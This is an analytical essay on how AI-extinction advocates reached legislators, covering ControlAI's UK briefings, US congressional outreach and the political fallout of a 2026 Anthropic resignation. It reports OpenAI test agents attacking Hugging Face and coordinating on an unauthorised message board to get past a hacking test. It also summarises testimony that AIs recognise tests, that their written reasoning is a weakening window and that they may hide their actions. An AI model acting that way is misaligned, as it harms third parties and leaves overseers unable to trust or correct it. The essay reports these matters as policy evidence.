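Belfield left open whether the community would stay united. He thought a larger field, whose members hadn't all been going to the same small conferences, might be less cohesive. But the most damaging split was among people who had known each other for decades. Hinton and LeCun had worked together in the 1980s and shared a Turing Award with Bengio.

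The size of the requests may have divided them as much as the growth of the field did. The 2015 letter called only for research. The extinction statement called for making the risk a global priority, and LeCun's company did not take part. SB 1047 would have required shutdown controls and allowed lawsuits, and by then the governor of California could choose which of the "godfathers of AI" to listen to.

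## Can little-known advocates persuade legislators directly?

The main test of how well little-known advocates can persuade legislators directly is a campaign by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The group started emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff working on the campaign.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from different parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Slightly over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

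About 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly meaning that they had occasionally used ChatGPT, for example to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. So although legislators may have staff to read for them, hardly anyone in these offices had time to read about AI.

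That picture is probably out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that members of the US Congress and their staff were using chatbots to write speeches, sort letters and draft amendments. But using a chatbot every day doesn't mean someone has heard why some people fear losing control of such systems.

García Martínez had first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Cold emails worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up, and nobody got angry about the follow-ups. She therefore did not need a well-placed friend to get a 45-minute meeting with an ordinary member. Contacts helped a little, since she ended meetings by asking which colleagues might be interested, and sometimes asked for an introduction.

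About one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would ever sign such a strongly worded statement.

### Borrowed authority

García Martínez did not rely on her own word because, she writes, "I lack the authority or perceived credibility" to make the case convincingly alone. If she began by saying that AI might cause human extinction, her listener would ask how, and she would have to talk about AI systems escaping human control before they had any reason to take her seriously.

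She began with the 2023 extinction statement instead. She handed over the list of signatories, explained who Hinton and Bengio were, pointed out the heads of the AI companies and let the parliamentarian read. Sometimes a parliamentarian would remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She waited until after they had read the list to explain why these people were worried.

Some parliamentarians suspected that the chief executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. She answered by citing Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, and employees who had been willing to lose millions of dollars in shares to speak. She also brought opinion polls and newspaper articles, and parliamentarians often asked to keep the articles.

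García Martínez told the parliamentarians about the risk directly, and a sheet of names made her believable. Although she had not invented the argument, she was not the trusted intermediary that the two-step flow requires, because most of them had never met her. The sheet filled the role that a friend or neighbour plays in the Columbia researchers' account. The people named on it were not in the room and presumably did not know about the meeting.

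It is unclear how much the list contributed, because she compared the two openings from her own impressions. She also used several kinds of evidence at once, so a parliamentarian may have cared less about Hinton than about the poll in which 87 percent of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

The statement that parliamentarians signed also relies on the authority of prominent people. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called for treating the risk of extinction as a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. García Martínez treats a signature as acknowledging the concern about extinction. That seems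 fair, but a cautious MP could sign while still undecided about that concern.

### What 125 supporters show

By January 2026 the campaign had grown to over 110 British supporters, with a success rate of about one in two lawmakers briefed, according to Andrea's (2026) summary of ControlAI's 2025 impact report.

The most thorough assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the other legislatures. The assessment is not independent. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, that ControlAI commented on the draft, and that it supplied much of the data.

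Briefings seem to account for only part of the support. lgonza and the co-author report a success rate of 48.5 percent among lawmakers who had not signed before the meeting. If each of 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker, that makes about 78 signatures, so more than 40 supporters must have signed some other way, such as by email. They attribute only five to ten signatures to messages from constituents. Some of the other supporters may have already agreed with the statement, and some may have signed because a colleague had, which would be cue-taking.

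Cue-taking might also help explain why the success rate rose from a third to a half, since each new signature makes signing less risky for the next legislator. But ControlAI kept improving its pitch, AI was in the news more, and some people briefed early may have signed later.

To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They found that its rate of about 94 supporters a year was among the fastest. That rate includes members of the Lords and of the smaller legislatures, however. Counting only MPs, and working from their figures for the campaigns that sought MPs' signatures in a similar way, the comparison is less flattering:

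| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI had a harder task than the comparison suggests. MPs already knew about climate change and the EU, and about 200,000 people wrote letters for the Big Ask. The comparison also includes only fairly successful campaigns. Matching Zero Hour is a good result for a few unknown people with a strange message, though not an extraordinary one.

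### The missing control group

Nobody knows how many of these lawmakers would have spoken out anyway. The one-in-three and one-in-two figures include only those who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to concerns about AI risk than those who ignored the invitation. Some supporters almost certainly knew the subject already. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's main web page, lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among them.

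lgonza and the co-author accept that media coverage might have persuaded some lawmakers without ControlAI. They reply that lawmakers had made such strong statements about extinction only in the UK, so ControlAI must have been the main cause. But after the Bletchley summit, British politicians had other reasons to be ahead.

Canada is better evidence of ControlAI's influence, because support appeared there after ControlAI sent someone. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers, almost alone, since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support a similar campaign. But Ishual was less of an outsider than García Martínez, having been a senior safety scientist in Bengio's research group.

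ControlAI could test this properly with little extra effort, because it tries to contact every lawmaker eventually. It could randomly choose whom to email first, wait a few months and compare those lawmakers with the ones it hasn't yet emailed, much as Zelizer did with research for state legislators. It could also randomly assign lawmakers to see the list of signatories at the start or end of a meeting. This would show whether famous names matter as much as García Martínez thinks, or whether a clear explanation is enough.

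### From a signature to a law

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, at level 1 they are convinced of it themselves, at level 2 they actively push for safety, and at level 3 they do so even at some personal sacrifice. A signature on ControlAI's statement firmly establishes only that a policymaker has reached level 0.

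A few supporters have gone further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI models to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it with him. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence that January.

By September Sobel was proposing to ban superintelligence outright. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back him. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that American legislators had a bill with the same aim.

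Cold emails had given ControlAI much less access to ministers, who could have agreed to what it was asking for. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department in charge of AI policy, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. The comparison is unfair because ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers (though it also briefed the prime minister's office), and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. Still, the campaign shows that a stranger can get a meeting with someone who will sign a letter, though getting one with the person who receives it seems to be much harder.

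### Congressional staff in 2023

An earlier attempt in Washington went similarly. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss some 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus worked at the Center for AI Safety, had little policy experience, and got most of the meetings by sending a short mass email to staff who covered technology.

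Orpheus had wondered whether staff would laugh at the idea of extinction, but most were open-minded, very busy, and grateful to meet someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. After the extinction statement came out at the end of May, Orpheus, who had helped to draft it, began to cite it in meetings. Some meetings must have taken place before then, and they don't seem to have gone badly, so citing eminent people may be less essential than García Martínez found. But Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control only as one of several dangers, which was an easier message to deliver.

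More discouragingly, agreement led to little action. Many staff seemed truly worried about extinction but were glad that somebody else was working on it. In about a tenth of offices, the member of Congress was interested enough to consider introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. A few staffers introduced Orpheus to a total of two members of Congress. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were able to help advance a bill, and Orpheus thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

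Orpheus's rate of four out of 50 to 70 is much lower than ControlAI's, but Orpheus counted committed allies and ControlAI counted signatures. If ControlAI counted allies the same way, its number might also be small. Staff often asked Orpheus for draft legislation, which it had not brought. They wanted a way to act on the problem, and a list of famous people worried about it would not have provided one.

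### Is ignorance the bottleneck?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, draws on its results in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He divides advocacy into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. He argues that most organisations behave as if persuasion were the hard part. They worry about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable in politics, so they talk to politicians about milder or more immediate problems.

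Alfour thinks this is backwards. He says most lawmakers have not heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and those who do hear about them care because they don't want to die. In his experience, persuasion is "literally the easiest step". He concludes that organisations should tell every lawmaker plainly what they believe, and consider compromises only afterwards. The "Spectre" of his title is a habit of finding clever reasons not to do this, which he blames partly on the AI safety community's friendships and jobs at AI companies.

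*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* makes a similar complaint about the drafting of California's SB 1047. It recounts urging people involved in the bill to be much more explicit about extinction, and says many people in AI policy are too cowardly in how they talk.

Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people before going to Washington. Several were in favour, most were unsure, and one prominent person explicitly did not want the meetings to happen. The worry was that someone who sounded alarmist or got basic facts wrong could leave staff with a bad impression of the whole subject and damage the work of people who had spent years earning their trust. Some of those people would also lose influence if they said everything they believed. Orpheus thought these fears were reasonable but had made the community far too discouraging to newcomers.

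ControlAI's record is good evidence against the strongest form of this worry. Politicians did not refuse to hear about extinction, and well over a hundred signed a statement that mentions it. But respectability can mean a mild message or a respected messenger, and ControlAI gave up only the mild message. Alfour writes that the evidence he shares most often is the extinction statement, because of who signed it. He also worries that it is getting old and that its signatories have since been less explicit. He seems to have counted their endorsement, the most persuasive part of the briefing, as information, but if lawmakers needed only information, it would hardly matter who had signed or when.

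Several readers thought Alfour was making too much of the signatures. One reply pointed out that only 35 of the 112 supporters at the time were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons, and that 33 MPs had backed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found just one, Ben Lake, who had said much about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied on experiments by Apollo Research, so some of the campaign's best material came from the technical work that Alfour calls a distraction.

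Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that to pass a law preventing companies from making a lot of money, they must accept the whole view behind it. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public steps, each harder than the last. The letter to Burnham is arguably such a step. But ignorance does not seem to explain the government's answer to it or the fate of the UK's promised AI bill. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89 percent of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real powers, yet the bill has stalled.

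### What members of Congress say

Public statements by US legislators give another way to check Alfour's theory. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) used one AI model, Claude, to search for what every member of Congress had said about AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the results. In January 2026, Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members. Only about 20 of the 535 seemed to take AGI seriously.

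The scores are noisy, and Roe checked only some of them. They fit Alfour's claim that most legislators had not thought about the subject, but they fit his claim about persuasion less well. Going by Roe's descriptions, about a third of the members who took AGI seriously were not particularly worried about its safety, and mostly feared that China would get it first. Telling these legislators that AI will soon be extremely powerful might only make them want to develop it faster.

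Ted Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, three of the members most concerned about safety, had technical backgrounds. Foster had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, and Beyer was taking a master's degree in machine learning at 75. All three could assess much of the argument themselves. Their colleagues could in principle take cues from them, but few seemed to be doing so by January.

Ten months later, much more concern was on record. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) rated 42 senators in the incoming Congress and 120 House members as having taken catastrophic risk seriously in public. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram checked the House less thoroughly than the Senate. The two counts used different scales, so they can't be used to measure how fast opinion changed.

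ControlAI had contacted more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, but its effect would be hard to isolate because so much else happened that year. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links the new proposals in Congress to fears, raised by several well-known cyber incidents, of developers losing control of their models. Party loyalty has also become more important. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes Democrats as mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans as mostly wanting fewer. A Republican who hears the argument for the first time now may also hear that it is a Democratic position. One of Roe's readers who works in policy also pointed out that a legislator can express concern and still vote against every bill.

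### A book talk at Harvard

Some direct evidence suggests that people who know little about AI risk are the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey and wrote the study.

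About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. One question asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. One person had heard nothing about the subject before. The others changed their answers as follows:

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Gave a lower one |
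|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers' average estimate rose by about 12 percentage points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance, and the other eight did not change theirs. Perhaps they already knew Soares's arguments, or perhaps Kestin's objections made more sense to them.

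The audience was also friendly from the start, with a median answer of around 50 percent before anyone spoke. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The survey took place on the spot, so it can't show whether the newcomers still felt the same way a month later.

The parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were mostly newcomers too, so the Harvard results support Alfour's view that such people respond when somebody explains the danger to them. But a person whose estimate rises by 12 points in an hour might lower it again after an hour with someone who argues the opposite. Several told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and those companies have presumably continued to do so.

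## What followed the public warnings from company staff in September 2026?

In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for action on AI within three days of a post on X by a researcher most of them had probably never heard of. ControlAI won over British lawmakers more slowly, largely one meeting at a time.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

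Legislators could have learned most of this in 2023, when the heads of both companies signed the extinction statement. The new part was Coxon's account of how his colleagues talked among themselves, and those colleagues were well placed to contradict him. Instead, several who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him in public:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.
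- Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.
- Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation because people had left AI companies with dire predictions before. Critics suspected hype, as some British parliamentarians had, and thought the companies also wanted rules that suited them. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That removes one motive for him to exaggerate, but not for the colleagues who stayed.

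Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. This is slightly unfair, because Coxon did suggest that pausing AI development could be a solution. But he had no bill or detailed plan to offer, and Ted Lieu and the congressional staff whom Orpheus met had wanted something like that.

### Why this warning and not the others

Several more senior people had said much the same since 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, got about a million in two days. Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September. (Fortune (2026) wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and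 one person can account for several.)

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry in the meantime, mostly because of data centres. Three polling and tracking organisations found that opinion on data centres turned in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict new data centres that summer. Politicians could now criticise AI companies with little risk of annoying voters, although the public's objections had little to do with extinction.

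He also suggests a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore not evidence that Coxon was more credible than Sharma. Similarly, Watts and Dodds found in their simulations that the state of the network mattered much more than who started the cascade.

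Neither explanation fully accounts for the weaker political response to *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed in July. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, who outranked Coxon, and data centres were already unpopular. One difference by September was that people knew more about an attack by OpenAI's own systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first, only one or two agents seemed responsible. METR investigated, and its findings came out on 26 August. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents had directly attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to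 get past a common hacking test.

People worried about loss of control had been predicting this kind of event, and it had now happened to a real company. Politicians could find it alarming without trusting Bostrom or Hinton.

The attack was also only one of several things that had drawn attention to AI in Washington before Coxon resigned:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities |
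| April | Senator Bernie Sanders hosts American and Chinese computer scientists who warn about AI |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House |
| 10 August | Sanders writes to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause |
| 26 August | METR's findings on the attack come out |
| 3 September | Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence; OpenAI releases its Astra model |
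| 8 September | Coxon resigns |

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the announcement of Mythos. Bullock noticed it most in Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act more than six weeks before Coxon's post. Obernolte's office describes the Act as a national, risk-based framework for advanced AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

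Sanders had also acted on AI risk before Coxon resigned. In Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, he cites the 2023 extinction statement and complains that there has been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. In his August letter to the companies, he pointed to recent safety incidents, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026). He proposed the ban five days before the resignation, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so.

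### Congress in the first week

The best account of how members of Congress responded is *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), published on 11 September. By then dozens had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

The lawmakers disagreed on what to do. Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" to turn an AI off. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had introduced the bill with him, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI altogether. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a special panel of members from both parties. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders.

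Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", although in 2024 he had accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext for policing speech. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to LaCasse.

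That is the most direct claim anyone has made that the post affected legislation, but it is hard to take literally. The report appeared less than two days after Coxon resigned, and three senators from two parties rarely get that far with a bill so quickly. It seems more likely that the senators or their staff were already considering a bill, and the resignation gave them a reason to hurry.

On 9 September, OpenAI also emailed some congressional offices, urging members to pass "foundational" safety legislation immediately. A member who called for action on 10 September may therefore have been responding to Coxon, to OpenAI, or to Axios, whose newsletter had urged members of Congress in particular to take note of the warnings.

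Many people in Congress remained unmoved. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that by 14 September he was talking about a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate negotiations. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical, fearing the result would let the industry police itself.

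Some Democrats were also unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender about Coxon, "I think he's wrong." People who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility with this lawmaker. But the lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, because having their own staff study AI at length would be a waste when the panel could "do that work for me".

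This lawmaker had heard the warning more or less directly from its source and rejected it. They were still willing to let a few colleagues study the subject on their behalf. Political scientists usually have to infer cue-taking from votes, but this member of Congress was openly planning to do it. Lieu and Bill Foster, who led the push for the committee, are among the few members with technical training, so the panel might well end up explaining Coxon's concerns to people who had ignored them when Coxon raised them.

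### The private briefing

Sanders responded faster than the party leaders. The day after Coxon's post, he invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. In his letter, quoted in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), he cited the post and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI.

He invited three speakers. Geoffrey Hinton was the most famous. Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, had already spoken at Sanders's event in April. Ajeya Cotra was the least well known, but unlike the others, she was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post first published on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

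Sanders began his letter with the words "As you know" and went on to describe the enormous attention AI had been getting, so he assumed that the other senators had already heard the news. He added his support and gave three experts an hour with whichever senators came. This resembles the second step of a two-step flow, except that Sanders was not the one who brought the senators the news.

Sanders's endorsement probably carried little weight with Republicans, because legislators mostly take cues from like-minded colleagues and he is one of the most left-wing senators. That may be one reason to bring in a Nobel laureate. The briefing was private, so it is hard to tell whether it changed any minds.

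On 23 September, a week after the briefing, Sanders joined Representative Greg Casar to present the bill Sanders had announced at the start of the month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

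### Kokotajlo's testimony

The Hugging Face attack also led to a Senate inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that his subcommittee planned to investigate OpenAI's role, and asked 16 questions about the attack. On 30 September the subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo told the senators that AI companies were trying to automate their own research, and that he thought they had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. People would then supervise AI systems roughly as a board supervises a company, and would have to rely on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on.

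He gave three reasons to expect that it would get harder to notice when an AI was pursuing the wrong goals. AIs increasingly realise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of an AI's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes down, but this is becoming less reliable. And AIs are getting so good at hacking that they might be able to cover up what they have done.

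Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he could not describe its current work from his own experience. Instead, he read senators two passages from a recent statement on AI risk by his former colleague Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable. Selsam had written that he barely looked at raw code any more, and that "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." Any senator could have read the statement, but probably few would have come across it on their own. This is a small but clear case of an intermediary passing an insider's views to legislators.

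Much of the argument in the rest of the talk relied on the Hugging Face attack. Kokotajlo argued that the agents knew they were going beyond their task and did it anyway, even though they had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

Unlike Coxon, he also made specific requests. He wanted the companies to be much more open, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research, and suggested a share such as 10 percent. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it.

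### The accord that the companies wrote

The day before Kokotajlo testified, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Few of the people who warned Congress in September seem to have been much involved in it.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, a report for the news site Semafor, traced the idea for the pledge to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sat next to Speaker Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests. Five people confirmed to Politico that Zuckerberg was the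 chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped with the text.

In the one-page accord, the signatories promise four layers of safety controls, including internal checks and outside audits, and their boards of directors are to review the auditors' reports. The accord had no penalties or timetable when it was signed. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary safeguards instead of new federal mandates.

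Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, arrived with a text that the others could sign. His success had little to do with public trust. Basu cites a September poll in which 74 percent of Americans lacked trust in AI executives. Access alone can't explain it either, because Dario Amodei, who had called for slowing AI down, also met Trump that day. Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

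The warnings may still have contributed. Rugaber and his colleagues at the Associated Press described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and without those fears the companies would have had less reason to promise anything. Safety advocates had also wanted outside audits since at least SB 1047. So the people raising the alarm may have created demand for a response, while someone with a different view of the problem decided what it would be.

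### Where Congress stood in December

*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI executives expected Democrats to do well in the November elections and in early October were already preparing for a Democratic Congress. The Democrats won sweeping victories. Within days the White House had called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

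Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress on 4 December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
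- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm their models do to others unintentionally, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three is law, and they do not include the bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating in September, supposedly because of Coxon.

On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Three months after Coxon's post, the only federal measure to come out of the episode was therefore the voluntary accord that Zuckerberg had drafted.

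### Direct message, two steps or events?

The simplest explanation is that legislators saw Coxon's warning and responded to it directly. The speed of their response supports this. Dozens of members of Congress spoke up within three days of his post, whereas officemates in Zelizer's experiments took weeks to follow each other. Three days left little time to wait for a trusted colleague to take a position. But speaking publicly doesn't necessarily mean that a member changed their mind. Lieu and Sanders had held their views for a long time, and others may have said what they already thought because reporters were suddenly asking. Cruz is the most likely to have changed his mind, but nobody has established when or why he did.

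The episode fits the two-step flow less well if the post is the first step and Sanders is the second. Coxon did not persuade Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence the week before. Luna and Cruz did not need Sanders to tell them about the post, since both had reacted before his briefing. A different kind of second step happened on X, where Hubinger and Marks vouched for Coxon to an audience that had no reason to know his name. If their replies made the difference, they did so as insiders endorsing a message the audience had already heard.

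The chronology supports the view that events were enough and nobody had to persuade anyone, but events can't explain why so many members spoke when they did. The FRONTIER Act, Sanders's letter to the companies and his proposed ban all came before Coxon resigned. Sharma's warning in February, before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, had far less effect. Yet the METR findings were public for almost two weeks without causing anything like the reaction of 9 September. Legislators also relied on others to interpret the attack. Until METR investigated, people thought one or two agents were involved, and a message board full of AI-written notes means little to a senator until someone like Cotra explains it.

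Most plausibly, the attack and the summer's other events made members of Congress ready to take the subject seriously, and the post gave them an occasion to speak. But this explanation rests largely on the order of events, and better evidence could overturn it.

A researcher could, for example, collect every statement about AI that members made between July and October and record whether each one mentions Coxon, the Hugging Face attack or a colleague. If most of the members who spoke in September had already said similar things in August, the post probably added little. If they were new to the subject and quoted Coxon, that would be evidence for the direct route. If members with a close ally who had spoken were more likely to speak in the following weeks than similar members without such an ally, that would be evidence of cue-taking. Emails within congressional offices would be better evidence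 because they would show who sent the post to whom.

An experiment could separate the effect of the message from that of the endorsements. Researchers could show congressional staff Coxon's post alone, with Hubinger's and Marks's replies, with a short account of the Hugging Face attack, or with both, and then ask how seriously their office should take the risk. Newly hired staff or state legislators would be better subjects than staff who have already seen all of this material.

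The select committee, if House Democrats create one, would allow a fairer test of the two-step flow than anything that happened in September. The anonymous lawmaker who thought Coxon was wrong has already said whom they intend to learn from. If that lawmaker's votes on AI change after the panel reports, and the votes of colleagues who ignore the panel do not, then a few trusted members will have changed votes that 150 million views did not.

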